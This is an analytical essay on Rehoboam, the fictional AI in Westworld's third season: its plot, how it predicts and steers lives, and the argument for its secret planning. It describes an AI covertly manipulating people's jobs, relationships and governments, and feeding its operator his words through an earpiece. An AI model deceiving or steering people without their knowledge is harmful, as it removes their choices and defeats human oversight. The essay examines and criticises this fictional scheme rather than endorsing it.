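# Rehoboam in Westworld: an AI that secretly plans human lives, and its exposure

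## The people, companies and machines of Westworld's third season

Rehoboam is a fictional artificial intelligence in the third season of *Westworld*, an American science fiction series that ran on HBO from 2016 to 2022. To keep society stable, it predicts the course of every human life and secretly steers people along it, largely by controlling which jobs and opportunities they get. Hardly anyone knows this until an android, Dolores Abernathy, sends everyone on earth Rehoboam's file on them. Riots follow, and by the end of the season a former soldier has ordered the machine to erase itself.

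Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy, who are married, created the series and took its premise from Michael Crichton's 1973 film about a robot theme park that goes wrong. HBO broadcast the eight episodes of the third season, subtitled *The New World*, between 15 March and 3 May 2020. HBO's press release, which appears in SpoilerTV's *Westworld* (2020), describes the series as a story about "the dawn of artificial consciousness and the question of free will". After two seasons mostly about artificial consciousness, the third turns to human free will. Nolan said beforehand that a big theme would be "algorithmic determinism" (The Playlist, *Jonathan Nolan Explains How ‘Blade Runner’ Influenced ‘Westworld’ Season 3*), which means, roughly, that software that sorts people ends up determining what becomes of them. A fourth season followed in 2022, and HBO cancelled the series before Nolan and Joy could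 make the fifth and last season they had planned.

### The park, the hosts and their loops

The company Delos runs theme parks for the very rich. One of them, Westworld, is a copy of the American Old West. Its inhabitants are hosts, artificial people that Delos builds and that visitors cannot tell from human beings. The visitors, called guests, pay heavily to spend time with the hosts. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Westworld* says they usually pay to have sex with the hosts or kill them. A host's programming prevents it from harming guests. After a host dies, technicians repair it, wipe its memory and send it back into the park to begin again.

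The host then begins its loop again, the scripted routine it repeats for as long as Delos keeps it in the same role. In one loop, the bandit Hector Escaton steals the safe from the saloon in the town of Sweetwater, but his gang fall out and kill one another before he can open it. The safe has always been empty, and the robbery can run again because nobody in the gang lives long enough to look inside.

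Hosts in a loop can vary their parts within strict limits, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, so a guest can talk to one and get a fresh answer. But a host cannot understand that it is living inside a game. If a guest speaks openly of the world outside, the host stiffens and falls back on its stock lines. A host can therefore make many small choices without being able to see what limits them. The third season applies this idea to humans, and uses "loop" to also mean the narrow course of life that Rehoboam sets for a person.

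Dolores is the oldest host still working. For about thirty years she has played a rancher's daughter outside Sweetwater, and guests have repeatedly assaulted and killed her in that role. In the first season, a software update lets some hosts recover memories that Delos had erased. Dolores becomes conscious, shoots Robert Ford, the park's co-founder, and starts an uprising. In the second season, she learns that Delos has secretly been recording its guests to reduce each of them to an algorithm, as part of an experiment in human immortality. She escapes to the mainland with a handful of "pearls", the processing cores that hold hosts' minds. She also keeps the encryption key to the guests' data, which makes her a target for anyone who wants to predict human behavior more accurately.

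Dolores begins the third season hostile to humans. In TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ Creators Give Us Insight Into Incite and Dolores’ Plans*, Nolan said she would "raise holy hell" on the people who took advantage of her, and Empire described her plan after the second season as taking revenge on humans and then taking their place. She does not intend to free them at this point. She may come to want that later, but how far her motives change is hard to determine.

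### The human world in 2058

The action moves to Los Angeles. Some summaries give the year as 2053, but the date given in the first episode is 2058, as Doux Reviews' *Westworld* (2020) noted with some surprise when the episode aired.

The Los Angeles of 2058 has clean air, plant-covered buildings, flying cars and very few signs of homelessness. Production designer Howard Cummings told the Los Angeles Times, in *This season, ‘Westworld’ imagines Los Angeles in 2058* (2020), that giant machines that take carbon out of the air have helped to solve global warming. Nothing seems repressive on the surface, he said, "but we find out there's something controlling everything." Nolan wanted this contrast because, he told the newspaper, real dystopias "look awfully inviting". It also means that a viewer who wants to defend Rehoboam can point to a city that works.

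The system works less well for people without money. The A.V. Club's *Dolores is back, with vengeance, as Westworld returns* describes a place where an algorithm dictates everyone's work, the rich are stuck on loops of their own, and the lower classes get by however they can. Some use Rico, a phone app that pays people to commit crimes, from robbing cash machines to kidnapping and murder. Caleb Nichols, a construction worker, repeats the official story when he says, "The system picks the right people for the right jobs," though he has not had much luck with it himself. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* singles out his line as the season's first glimpse of Rehoboam.

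Incite, the company behind Rehoboam, collects data on people. It supplied the data from which Rehoboam was developed and serves as the system's public face. The machine stands in the lobby of Incite's headquarters, where visitors can see it. People know that Rehoboam exists and that governments use it for planning, but they don't know that it also plans their lives.

The Daily Dot lists the builds in order as Saul, David, Solomon and Rehoboam, after the biblical kings, and notes that the kingdom of Israel split in two under Rehoboam. Nolan has said in an interview that he was thinking of John Brunner's novel *Stand on Zanzibar*, in which a corporation keeps an AI named after an Assyrian king, Shalmaneser, in its lobby, so the name may not have been meant to foreshadow the ending. Solomon is the only earlier build that matters to the plot. The Serac brothers built it, and Engerraund Serac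 later shut it away in a facility in Mexico.

A trailer for the season, cited by The Daily Dot, dates the start of Solomon to 17 April 2039, nineteen years before the story opens. Rehoboam must be younger still, so on these dates an adult like Caleb grew up at least partly without it. Wrong Questions' *Deus Ex* (2020) nevertheless describes Rehoboam as having shaped every human life "for decades", which is how the season feels.

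### The people around the machine

Engerraund Serac, the season's antagonist, controls Rehoboam. He is the richest man in the world, but almost nobody outside Incite has heard of him. As boys, he and his brother Jean-Mi survived the nuclear destruction of Paris, and they set out to build a machine that would stop humanity from destroying itself. Jean-Mi was more gifted than his brother but less stable. Rehoboam eventually marked him as an outlier, a person it cannot reliably predict or control, and Serac locked him up.

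The brothers got the data and money they needed from Liam Dempsey Sr., the co-founder of Incite. He was persuaded when their machine predicted the markets correctly, according to Nerd Union's *Genre” Westworld Season 3 Episode 5*, and he remained mainly interested in using it to make money. Serac later killed him and passed the death off as a plane crash. His son, Liam Dempsey Jr., is now the public face of the company and understands very little of what it owns.

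Caleb is a former soldier who works in construction by day and takes milder jobs on Rico to cover his bills. He believes he lost his closest friend, Francis, in combat. He is the only ordinary person the season follows closely, so viewers learn most of what they know about life under Rehoboam through him. The Ringer (2020) treats him as the season's "case study" and compares Rehoboam, which wrote his life story, with Ford, who wrote the hosts' stories.

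Maeve Millay, another host, once ran the saloon in Sweetwater and can control other hosts through the network that connects them. She wants to get back to her daughter, who is in the Sublime, a virtual world where many hosts took refuge and which humans cannot enter. Serac offers to reunite them if she stops Dolores. Bernard Lowe was head of programming until he discovered that he was a host himself, built in the image of the park's dead co-founder, Arnold Weber. Dolores brought him out of the park knowing that he would oppose her. He spends the season trying to find out what she is planning, and he fears it will end the human race.

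The third season keeps the central situation of the original *Westworld* almost intact, in which people follow a script they cannot see, someone else profits from it or believes in it, and then one of them finds out. The encyclopedia's critic writes that "almost nothing" of the original survives, which is true of the scenery, since the saloon and the ranch are gone.

### What happens, in order

Dolores copies her own mind into several host bodies, so in what follows she is sometimes in two places at once.

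1. **"Parce Domine".** Under a false name, Dolores becomes the girlfriend of Liam Dempsey Jr. in order to reach Rehoboam. He turns out to have no real access. His head of security, Martin Connells, sees through her and tries to kill her. She forces Serac's name out of him, and a host with Connells's face and her own mind kills him and takes his job. Caleb, whom Connells's men had hired through Rico to bring a car and drugs, finds her bleeding and helps her.
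2. **"The Winter Line".** Serac brings Maeve into the real world and asks her to stop Dolores.
3. **"The Absence of Field".** Caleb has made himself a target on Rico by helping Dolores. She rescues him and shows him what his profile contains: Rehoboam predicts that he will kill himself within about ten years, and for that reason it keeps him out of better work. He joins her. "At least this way... I get to decide who I wanna be," he tells her, in dialogue that IMDb's *Westworld (TV Series)* reproduces.
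4. **"The Mother of Exiles".** Dolores and Caleb steal Liam's fortune and then corner Liam himself.
5. **"Genre".** Liam gives up his private key to Rehoboam. The Connells copy uses it at Incite and, on Dolores's order, sends every person in the world their own profile. Disorder breaks out within minutes. Ash, a woman who has worked Rico jobs with Caleb, reads what the machine held and shoots Liam dead.
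6. **"Decoherence".** Serac moves to take over Delos, whose data on its guests he has wanted all along.
7. **"Passed Pawn".** Dolores and Caleb reach the facility in Mexico where Serac keeps Solomon. There Caleb learns that he is an outlier himself. Serac's people had put him through reconditioning, the forced alteration of an outlier's memory and behaviour, and had then used him to hunt down others like him. He also learns that he killed Francis. Solomon gives him a strategy against Serac. Maeve arrives and has all but won her fight with Dolores when Dolores sets off an electromagnetic pulse that disables them both, and Solomon with them.
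8. **"Crisis Theory".** Caleb puts Dolores's mind into a new body in Los Angeles and carries Solomon's drive to Incite through streets full of rioters. Maeve captures Dolores for Serac, who connects her to Rehoboam, fails to find the key to the Delos data and has her memories erased one by one. Before the last of them goes, Dolores wins Maeve over. Maeve has also noticed that Serac is repeating words that Rehoboam feeds him through an earpiece. She kills his guards and wounds him. A program from Solomon, hidden in Dolores's last memory, passes control of Rehoboam to Caleb, and he tells it to erase itself.

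Some coverage of the season gets these details wrong. In Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Recap*, Caleb fires the shot that kills Liam and Maeve sets off the pulse in Mexico, but in the episodes Ash shoots Liam and Dolores sets off the pulse. TheWrap's interview *‘Westworld’ EPs on Dolores’ Finale Fate, Hale’s New Plan* gives the finale the title of the sixth episode. The error about Liam matters most, because it makes Caleb the killer of a helpless captive shortly before he decides everybody else's future.

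Viewers disagree over whether Rehoboam protected people or trapped them, because the events of the season support both views. Den of Geek calls Serac a villain with "a noble goal", since his machine had been holding off a collapse. Denise Thé, who wrote the finale with Nolan, says in GamesRadar+'s *Westworld showrunners answer one of our biggest questions* that Dolores found humans "enslaved in many ways like hosts".

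## How Rehoboam predicts, sorts and removes people

Thé's comparison of humans with hosts depends on what Rehoboam does to people, which the season explains gradually. Liam Dempsey Jr. gives the official version in the first episode, Dolores gives a much darker one in the third, and Serac tells his side in the fifth. Viewers learn what happens to the outliers only in the seventh. None of these characters is neutral, and viewers have filled many of the gaps between their accounts with guesses.

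### The machine in the lobby

The machine Liam shows Dolores is a huge, dark metal sphere with red lights inside. According to Refinery29, he tells her that his father sketched the design in a weekend and took fifteen years to build it. He says his father believed that unrealized potential was the world's biggest problem, and that the world would improve "if you could chart a course for every single person".

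Liam's account gets the machine's history wrong. The Serac brothers designed it and Liam's father took the credit, according to the fan-written Westworld Wiki's *Rehoboam*. Liam's description of what the machine does is fairly accurate, leaving out only that people have no say in the course and don't know they are on it.

The lobby display comes from Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), where the AI belongs to a corporation called General Technics. Nolan told Insider that companies like Google and Facebook keep their hardware out of sight partly because it needs so much power. Rehoboam is a quantum computer, and he thought its owners would want to show it off. "This is just good PR," he said. He said schoolchildren could walk around it and see there was nothing to be afraid of, while "only a handful of human beings" might understand what it was doing.

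Nolan also said that the name was a homage to Brunner and had nothing to do with the Bible. Dan Selcke of Winter Is Coming, who reported the interview, doesn't quite believe him, because the names of the successive builds follow the biblical order too neatly. Both are probably right, since Nolan could have taken the idea of naming a computer after an ancient king from Brunner and then taken a series of kings from the Bible. Nolan added that *Stand on Zanzibar* ends badly for most people but well enough for its AI, which fares better than Rehoboam.

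### From personal data to a copy of the world

In dialogue that The Ringer quotes, Dolores tells Caleb that the founders fed Rehoboam everyone's raw data: "Every purchase, job search, doctor visit, romantic choice, call, text." Rehoboam uses this data to make what she calls a "mirror world", a simulated copy of the real one that includes a model of each person.

Barría-Rodríguez (2021) notes in *Westworld y el canon conservador*, a study of all eight episodes, that the brothers' first big test was to predict the financial markets. They then turned to human lives, which were harder to predict and required far more data. The first version to show real promise was Solomon build 0.06, which in 2039 could work out the events of the previous few decades from historical data, according to the Westworld Wiki. Testing a forecasting machine on past events is sensible because the testers already know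 the answers, but it doesn't show that the machine can forecast a world it is also changing, which Serac later used it to do.

The season never explains how the mirror world works inside, but Liam gives a hint when he says that the builders lost track of how many thoughts the machine has per second, then corrects himself: "Not thoughts, exactly, strategies." To steer a person, Rehoboam has to compare the courses that person's life could take, not just predict the most likely one. For example, it has to predict what a man will do if he gets a promotion and what he will do if he doesn't. The finale shows one such conditional forecast, when Serac shows Caleb Rehoboam's prediction of what will follow if he carries out Solomon's plan. Rehoboam may run a similar comparison for every job application on earth, but no character says so.

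The phrase "mirror world" also led CBR to wonder, after the third episode, whether Maeve was inside Rehoboam and whether Caleb and Dolores might be living in the simulation too. The theory turned out to be wrong, and later episodes treat the events in Los Angeles as real.

### How a forecast becomes a restriction

Rehoboam's best-documented way of steering people is through work. Caleb believes that "the system" matches people to jobs, and Dolores confirms that it is holding him back. How the decision reaches an employer is less clear. According to the Westworld Wiki, every company needs Rehoboam's help to do business, so employers presumably check applicants with Incite's system and accept the result. If so, the manager who turns Caleb down may not know of any plan for his life.

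CBR extends this to a whole system in which Rehoboam picks out promising children, gives them opportunities and pushes the others down. This generalizes from Caleb's case alone, though the inference is a natural one. The season follows no child whom Rehoboam favors, and Liam, the one highly privileged young man it does follow, inherited his position.

The evidence about marriage and children is a few words in Caleb's on-screen profile, which advises against his marrying and denies him approval to have children. The episode doesn't explain who would stop him. In the fifth episode, a character claims that the people behind the machine tell everyone how to live and whom to love, as Barría-Rodríguez records, and keep everyone in a loop. This supports the idea that Rehoboam interferes in love affairs generally, although the speaker explains the method no more than Dolores does.

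Rehoboam may also control credit, though viewers have to infer this from the way it treats jobs. It has a record of what everyone buys, and if it denies people good jobs because it rates them a poor investment, it would probably deny them loans for the same reason.

The seventh episode reveals that Rico, the crime app that people with dead-end jobs use to make some money, is part of the system, though at first it seems to operate outside it. Flicks' *Aaron Paul gets a big reveal in Westworld episode 7* credits Serac's side with creating it. Firstpost's *Westworld Season 3, Episode 7 review* describes it as part of Incite and Rehoboam, and says some of its jobs are disguised assassinations. Rico is useful to Serac because the people who take its jobs don't ask who is paying. When Caleb turns to Rico because ordinary work doesn't cover his bills, he moves from one part of Rehoboam's system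 to another.

### Caleb's profile

Dolores takes Caleb to breakfast to explain all this. She chooses the diner he visits on the same day every year and orders his exact meal, down to the number of cherries in his strawberry shake. Caleb is rattled but not very impressed, because everyone knows that companies collect data.

Then Dolores hands Caleb a transcript. When he was eight, his mother brought him to this diner, sat him down in this booth, and left. She had schizophrenia, and about six months later she went into an institution. The transcript contains his conversation with a waitress, who gave him the same meal out of pity, according to Bundel in *Caleb & Dolores' Connection On 'Westworld' Isn't What Fans Expected*. The record even includes the clothes he was wearing and the food he threw up.

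The recording of Caleb at eight is probably older than Rehoboam. Its predecessor, Solomon, dates from 2039, so anyone who turned eight before then would be over 27 if the story takes place in 2058, or over 22 if it takes place in 2053, the year The Ringer gives. Caleb has already finished an army career, so he is most likely older than 27. Rehoboam did not need to be watching him, because someone's device picked up the conversation, someone kept it, and it went into Rehoboam years later with the rest of the data.

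Next Dolores takes him to a pier and shows him Rehoboam's prediction that he will kill himself there in 10 to 12 years. The Westworld Wiki attributes the prediction to his history of depression and his mother's illness. CBR adds the trauma of his time in the army, and Den of Geek points to his habit of visiting that same pier. A psychiatrist might use the same kind of evidence, but would not normally predict the location and a two-year window.

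The prediction leads to restrictions on Caleb's life. The Ringer reports that Incite considers him fit only for manual labor or armed work. His profile includes the note "Marriage not recommended", and Bundel gives the next line as "Children not approved". Dolores tells him that what matters is "who they'll let you become". She thinks these restrictions help bring about the predicted suicide.

Most recaps treat the suicide forecast as the reason for everything else in Caleb's profile, because that is how Dolores presents it. But Barría-Rodríguez notes that in the fifth episode the system also forbids outliers to have children, and Caleb later learns that he is one. The line about children could therefore come from his status as an outlier, even without the suicide forecast. CBR goes further than Dolores and says the machine actively works to make sure that a predicted suicide takes place.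 Nothing in Caleb's profile shows this; it shows only that the system withholds resources from him.

Rehoboam also updates its forecasts as events happen. Earlier in the same episode, two men who want the bounty on Dolores kidnap Caleb and use an implant in his mouth to push him towards a heart attack. As they do this, his life expectancy in Incite's data drops. The host posing as Connells sees the drop and tells Dolores, who arrives in time to save Caleb. The surveillance that keeps him on a building site helps him here only because an intruder is reading the data.

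### Watching for divergences

Rehoboam detects when its plan for billions of people is going wrong by marking divergences, which are events that depart from the course it predicted. On screen, a thin black-and-white ring swells or spikes where a divergence has occurred. In the finale, a point appears at about four o'clock on the ring, and the picture zooms in and labels it as Los Angeles. Other captions in the early episodes read "Anomalies" and "Elevated Scrutiny". Den of Geek takes these to be Rehoboam's reports to itself, which is a safe inference because Serac wears the same ring on his wrist.

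Barría-Rodríguez reads the ring on Serac's watch as an eclipse, in which the alignment of sun and moon represents order. Serac uses the same image when he recalls that "the sun and the moon" were aligned for a while. The ring falls out of balance when Dolores releases the profiles and moves back towards balance when Incite takes over Delos.

Cheat Sheet describes a teaser for the season in which the ring spikes for the Hong Kong protests and the impeachment of Donald Trump, then for invented events such as an ecological collapse in Indonesia and a Russian civil war. The ring flattens out once Solomon build 0.06 appears. The teaser is advertising, and it makes the machine look more successful than the episodes do.

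Rehoboam is much better at detecting a disturbance than at explaining it. Three months after the disaster at the Delos parks, it detects a threat to its own systems, and Liam can't find the cause. An associate of Serac's tells Liam that someone is testing the system and got in by abusing the trust of a person with access. The associate is right, and Dolores, who is sleeping with Liam, is listening from the building next door. Serac identifies her only later. Rehoboam presumably has trouble with Dolores because it has no lifetime record of her purchases and phone calls, though this isn't stated in the first episode.

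CBR noticed that the ring appears before nearly every scene of the first episode and is missing from the third. Incite's data still registers the attempt on Caleb's life in the third episode as it happens, so CBR's suggestion that the action there escapes the machine's attention can't be right in general. Serac does admit to blind spots, though. TV Obsessive quotes him on "little white spaces", rare moments when randomness enters a life and leaves it free. He then kills Liam's father beside the wreck of a jet he brought down. The reviewer thinks Rehoboam couldn't have predicted this murder. Serac may have arranged a white space for himself.

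### The president of Brazil

Once Serac knows what is coming, he can act before anyone else sees a reason to. At the start of the fifth episode, for example, a violent regional movement is forming in Brazil, and Serac orders the country's president, whom The A.V. Club calls corrupt, to stop it. According to Barría-Rodríguez, Serac threatens to devalue the currency and remove the president from power if he refuses. The deadline is six weeks, according to the Westworld Wiki, by which time Serac would be talking to the president's replacement.

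The scene shows how Rehoboam governs countries without holding any office. Serac uses the forecast of unrest to decide where to apply pressure. The other forecast, that the government will fall in six weeks, is frightening because he can make it happen on that schedule. The president can't check the calculation and has little to gain by treating it as a bluff, since if Serac is right, the president will lose both the currency and his job.

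The episode doesn't explain how Serac would wreck Brazil's currency by himself. Viewers are probably meant to accept that he could because he is the richest person in the world and owns Rehoboam, which was first used to predict markets. Governments also rely on Rehoboam for their planning, so he could do a lot of harm just by giving one of them bad advice. In the same episode, he uses information from Rehoboam to control other governments around the world.

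### What happens to outliers

Threats work on a president because Serac can predict how a president will respond, but they are no use against someone he can't predict. In the fifth episode, Serac explains that outliers still made the world fall apart in every projection, and that he came to see his brother as one.

Serac removes these outliers from society altogether because Rehoboam can't plan around them. By contrast, Rehoboam can easily forecast a short, unhappy life, and it plans around people with such poor prospects by denying them opportunities.

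Jean-Mi, who had schizophrenia, was among the first people removed. Serac justified locking him up by telling Liam's father that Jean-Mi had planned to kill him. Because Jean-Mi had done so much of the work on Solomon, the machine "inherited" some of his illness, as Gizmodo Australia (2020) puts it, and Serac shelved it and moved on to Rehoboam. It makes no medical sense for a computer to catch schizophrenia from its programmer. The season also gives Caleb's mother the same illness, and Rehoboam counts it against her son. The Spool places Jean-Mi's frozen body at the center of Solomon's mainframe in Mexico, where the machine still speaks in his voice.

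At the Mexican facility, Serac tries to turn outliers back into people Rehoboam can use. Reconditioning makes the inmates doubt their purposes, their identities or what is real, so that Serac's staff can reshape them and send them home. The inmates wear augmented-reality goggles. In a recording, Serac promises that the treatment leaves them with their "rough edges rubbed smooth", according to Flicks. The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* compared the treatment with an adventure story in which the hero sends beaten villains to a hospital to have their brains rewired, and everyone regards this as a happy ending.

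Solomon gives the treatment's success rate as 10 percent, according to The Ringer (2020) and several other recaps. Caleb was among the first patients and the first successes.

The other nine go into cold storage. Caleb and Dolores find a warehouse that holds thousands of unconscious people, according to TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Reveals the Truth About Caleb’s Past in Episode 7 (RECAP)*. Official records usually list them as dead or missing, so nobody looks for them. In a message recorded for his brother, Serac says he will one day have what he needs to edit the sleepers and restore them as better versions of themselves, the Daily Dot reports. The episode doesn't show anyone who has left storage cured.

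### Caleb's own past

Caleb goes to Mexico believing he knows how Francis died. They served together in Crimea, hunting rebel leaders. In dialogue that Flicks quotes, he tells a therapist that analysts had a "strategy engine" that searched the data and gave the unit its targets. An attack killed everyone in the unit except Caleb and Francis. They captured a rebel leader, their transport out never came, and Francis and the prisoner died when they tried to leave on foot.

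Some of this happened. The attack did destroy the unit, but the army then discharged both men, and they ended up at Serac's facility, where reconditioning worked on them. Serac's people then used Rico to send them after other outliers. They took pills that soldiers use to fight better during these jobs, and according to Flicks, Caleb caught hundreds of people. He lost the memory of each job, and what remained blurred into his memories of the war.

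The rebel leader was really Whitman, a businessman who ran the company that made the pills and had become a target by asking too many questions about them. While Caleb and Francis held him prisoner, he warned Caleb that Rico would offer Francis the job of killing Caleb. Francis admitted that it had, and Caleb shot him before he could do it. Another round of treatment made Caleb remember the killing as a death in combat.

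After the fifth episode, CBR guessed that Serac might send outliers to war. But Caleb had already been a soldier when Serac made him fight again at home, and he could remember the later fighting only as part of the earlier war.

The revelation also changes the meaning of the profile from the third episode. The profile limited Caleb to manual labor or carrying a gun, and for a time Serac gave him the gun. It also contains a precise forecast for a man whom Rehoboam supposedly can't forecast. Reconditioning most likely made him predictable again, at least until Dolores appeared.

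The outlier program's policy seems to have been to store the people whom hunters brought in alive. Barría-Rodríguez stresses that the program contains people and doesn't exterminate them, and the warehouse and the trouble Serac takes over his brother support this. But Whitman and Francis both died, and recaps variously call Caleb and Francis bounty hunters and assassins.

### Who commands whom

Liam calls himself a figurehead, though the public believes that he runs Incite and that Incite controls Rehoboam. He tells Dolores that nobody knows what the machine is doing except "its original architect", whom he won't name because Rehoboam would report him and he would be killed. Liam can access only the machine's outer layers, and since his father's death he has been unable to change it or shut it down. But his private key can open Serac's records and everyone's profile.

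Serac, Rehoboam's architect, seems to be in sole command for most of the season. He reads the ring on his watch, gives orders to presidents and decides which people disappear. Westworld Wiki's *Crisis Theory* describes how this changes in the finale, when Maeve, who can pick up signals between machines, hears Rehoboam talking to Serac through a hidden earpiece just before he speaks. She tells him what he is about to say, and he admits that the machine guides him. She recognizes the arrangement because Delos used to write her lines too.

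The finale doesn't reveal how long Rehoboam has been telling Serac what to say, which leaves its role in his earlier actions uncertain. If it was already guiding him in Brazil, then Rehoboam devised the threat to the president and Serac only delivered it. The finale does show that Serac values the guidance enough to give up speaking for himself. He evidently regards this as loyalty to the plan, which makes some sense given his belief that human improvisation nearly ended the world.

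Serac depends on Rehoboam's advice, but the machine obeys whoever controls it, so it is not simply the real ruler. After Dolores's last memory passes control to Caleb, Rehoboam ignores Serac's order to call the police. When Caleb tells it to erase itself, it does so without argument, even as Serac begs it not to. This suggests that it has no ambitions of its own.

In the fourth season, Caleb and Maeve team up to destroy the last remaining Rehoboam, which implies that there were several around the world. The Westworld Wiki says it is unclear whether the others were still running after the one in Los Angeles erased itself.

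## Serac's case that hidden planning protects humanity

Serac makes his case mostly to listeners who aren't human. He tells Maeve part of it when he wants her help. In the fifth episode he tells Rehoboam the rest, explaining why he and his brother built it. This is probably the most honest version of his case in the season, since he has little reason to lie to a machine that already holds his file.

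### From the ruins of Paris to a machine god

In the fourth episode, Maeve wakes in a bar in Singapore and remarks that Serac could at least have taken her to Paris. He tells her that Paris is gone. According to Michelle Jaworski's Daily Dot article *In episode 4, ‘Westworld’ pulls off a heist and delivers some answers*, he then says that he and his brother saw the city in smoke and flames while people in hazmat suits urged them to stay away. A trailer for the season dates this to 9 October 2025 and labels it a "Thermonuclear Incident". The boys survived because they had been playing on the outskirts of the city, according to Elite Daily.

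Everyone who knew Serac, except his brother Jean-Mi, died in an instant. In the speech to Rehoboam, which Barría-Rodríguez gives in Spanish, Serac says that Jean-Mi kept the two of them alive until rescuers found them. Serac wanted to stay, but his brother told him that there was a time to leave things behind. When Serac said that God had abandoned them, Jean-Mi answered that God had never existed.

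Serac and his brother decided to make a god. "Humankind was hurtling toward extinction," Serac says in the English dialogue quoted in Jaworski's *‘Westworld’ pulls back the curtain on one of its most mysterious characters*. "We needed a god to save us." As he speaks, the episode shows crowds fighting the police, a hurricane and a burning barricade, so his fear covers much more than nuclear weapons. He had already told Maeve that human history was mostly chaos, one catastrophe after another, and that he had changed this. "For the first time, history has an author," he says in the trailer's wording, which CBR quotes.

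Serac doesn't say who destroyed Paris when he tells his story, and TV Obsessive noted that the show still hadn't explained it by the fifth episode. This leaves a gap in his argument that the whole species is the danger, because if a few people fired the weapon, a survivor might conclude instead that the world should guard its weapons better. A child who has lost everyone he knew might well see all of humanity as the danger, but the loss of one city doesn't prove it.

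Serac seems sincere about wanting to protect humanity. Doux Reviews (2020), in a review of the fourth episode, saw that he was trying to win Maeve's sympathy but still thought his wish was genuine. Its review of the fifth episode compares him with Robert Ford, the park's co-founder. Both men think they have the right to decide the fate of the human race, but Doux Reviews calls Ford a tired pessimist and Serac a hopeful optimist. Serac thinks that people are worth saving and that he can improve them.

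### What Dempsey Sr. wanted

Serac wants the machine to ensure humanity's survival, but Liam Dempsey Sr. told the public it would improve their lives. His son remembers him as wanting to end unrealized potential by charting a course for everyone. In the season's first teaser, an advertisement for Incite, Dempsey says that the world is messy but life doesn't have to be. According to Den of Geek, he claims the company's algorithm can solve problems as big as climate change or as personal as which career to choose.

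In Serac's flashbacks, Dempsey cares mainly about money. The brothers needed the masses of sensitive personal data he had gathered before privacy laws stopped this. When their prototypes could predict the past but not the future, he threatened to shut the project down. According to TV Obsessive, the brothers then stole $5 million from him and turned it into $100 million by investing on the machine's predictions. After that he backed them fully. The Ringer's *Who Can Stop Dolores on ‘Westworld’?* (2020) reports that he grew rich from the system for about a decade before he became curious about how it worked.

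Serac tells this story, and he killed Dempsey, so he has a motive for making Dempsey look greedy. Liam Jr., who describes Dempsey more favorably, may be repeating the company's advertising. Dempsey could also have wanted both to help people and to get rich, since a machine that matches people to the right jobs would make its owner a fortune.

Dempsey's last decision, to go public about Serac's treatment of outliers, is harder to explain by greed, because he stood to lose more money from it than almost anyone. He had come across the rooms where Serac was keeping them. According to The Ringer, Serac told him that humanity had no future while such people remained among them. Dempsey thought this had gone too far and tried to expose it, but Serac killed him first.

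### The argument step by step

Nobody in the season sets out the whole argument for Rehoboam, but it comes to something like this:

1. If nobody plans its future, humanity will destroy itself.
2. Rehoboam can foresee the disasters that would destroy humanity, and can prevent them.
3. It can do this only as long as people don't know that it is planning their lives.
4. The survival of humanity matters more than the freedom people lose.

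Therefore Serac is right to run Rehoboam, and right to hide what it does.

Serac's argument requires only that extinction is worse than being steered, which most people would grant. TV Obsessive objects that no one can objectively know what is best for the entire human race, and that it is hubris to think otherwise, but Serac doesn't need to know what is best to make this argument. He also assumes that nothing less drastic would work, which he never tries to show.

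The season offers three pieces of evidence for Serac's claim that unplanned humanity is heading for extinction: the destruction of Paris, the riots and storms, and Solomon's projections. Solomon tells its visitors in Mexico that Serac had it run projections for saving humanity, and that the world collapsed in all of them until he began removing outliers. No one outside the project ever checks these projections. But Solomon then gives Caleb a strategy for defeating Serac, so it has no obvious reason to overstate the support for Serac's theory.

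The claim that Rehoboam can prevent disasters has more support. The early version beat the markets. In Brazil, Serac uses the machine's forecast to restrain a president who, according to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Review*, was robbing the country and about to set off a deadly revolution. Solomon reports that crime, hunger and want fell worldwide once the removal of outliers began. If this is true, Serac has kept a very large number of people alive and fed.

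But none of this shows that Serac has prevented extinction. The machines have had nineteen years at most. As far as the season tells us, no city was lost to a nuclear weapon between the bombing of Nagasaki in 1945 and the destruction of Paris in 2025, and nobody had planned those eighty years. The fall in hunger and crime is better evidence, because both happen every year and can be counted. Serac thinks the machine is unfinished, and he wants the data Delos collected on its guests because, as Jaworski explains, it would give him a more complete map of human beings.

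The need for secrecy is the least supported part of Serac's case. Den of Geek says Rehoboam knows that the extinction Serac fears would follow if people learned it was guiding their individual lives, but this is the reviewer's paraphrase, and other recaps of the episode don't repeat it. The claim is still plausible, because a forecast of what people will do may stop being accurate once they have read it, and people who learn that a machine has held them back will want to get rid of it. Liam Jr. warns Dolores that the profiles will lead to suicides and murders, and he is soon murdered himself.

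But Liam's warning is about telling everyone suddenly, after years of deceit. Incite could have told people from the start that it was advising employers and governments on how to avoid a collapse. Some people would have refused to cooperate, and the system might have worked less well, or not at all. Serac can't know how well it would have worked, because he never tried it.

The step Serac states most directly is that survival outweighs freedom. When Dolores tells him that his god can't protect his people, he answers, "I would sacrifice much more to protect my kind." The best argument for this is that the dead have no freedom either. If the only choice is between restricted lives and extinction, someone who cares about freedom should choose restricted lives, because survivors may win their freedom back later.

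However, other people bear most of the sacrifices Serac makes, though he did lose his brother. In the fourth episode, he interrogates a captive by making him watch, through a pair of glasses, what will happen to his children if he doesn't help. Serac's argument also covers only the restrictions that human survival requires. It might justify restraining a president who is about to start a war, but it doesn't obviously justify keeping Caleb on a building site, unless giving him a better job would make human extinction more likely.

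### Rehoboam as a conservative machine

In the fullest scholarly treatment of Serac's position, a 2021 paper, Barría-Rodríguez takes it seriously as political thought. He calls Rehoboam "the culminating machine of the counterrevolution" and argues that it belongs to a conservative tradition that expects disorder to prevail unless something holds it back.

He borrows the idea of counterrevolution from the political theorist Corey Robin, who holds that conservatism is an active doctrine that grows in response to movements from below. On this account, a conservative thinker usually starts from a shock. The Anglo-Irish statesman Edmund Burke witnessed the Gordon Riots of 1780 in London before he wrote against the French Revolution, and Serac's shock was the destruction of Paris.

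Barría-Rodríguez draws on Burke's principle that people are fit for liberty only so far as they can restrain their own appetites. In Burke's view, society can't exist unless some power controls will and appetite, and if people lack that power within themselves, it has to come from outside. Barría-Rodríguez sees Rehoboam as this outside power, which leaves alone the people who restrain themselves and contains the rest.

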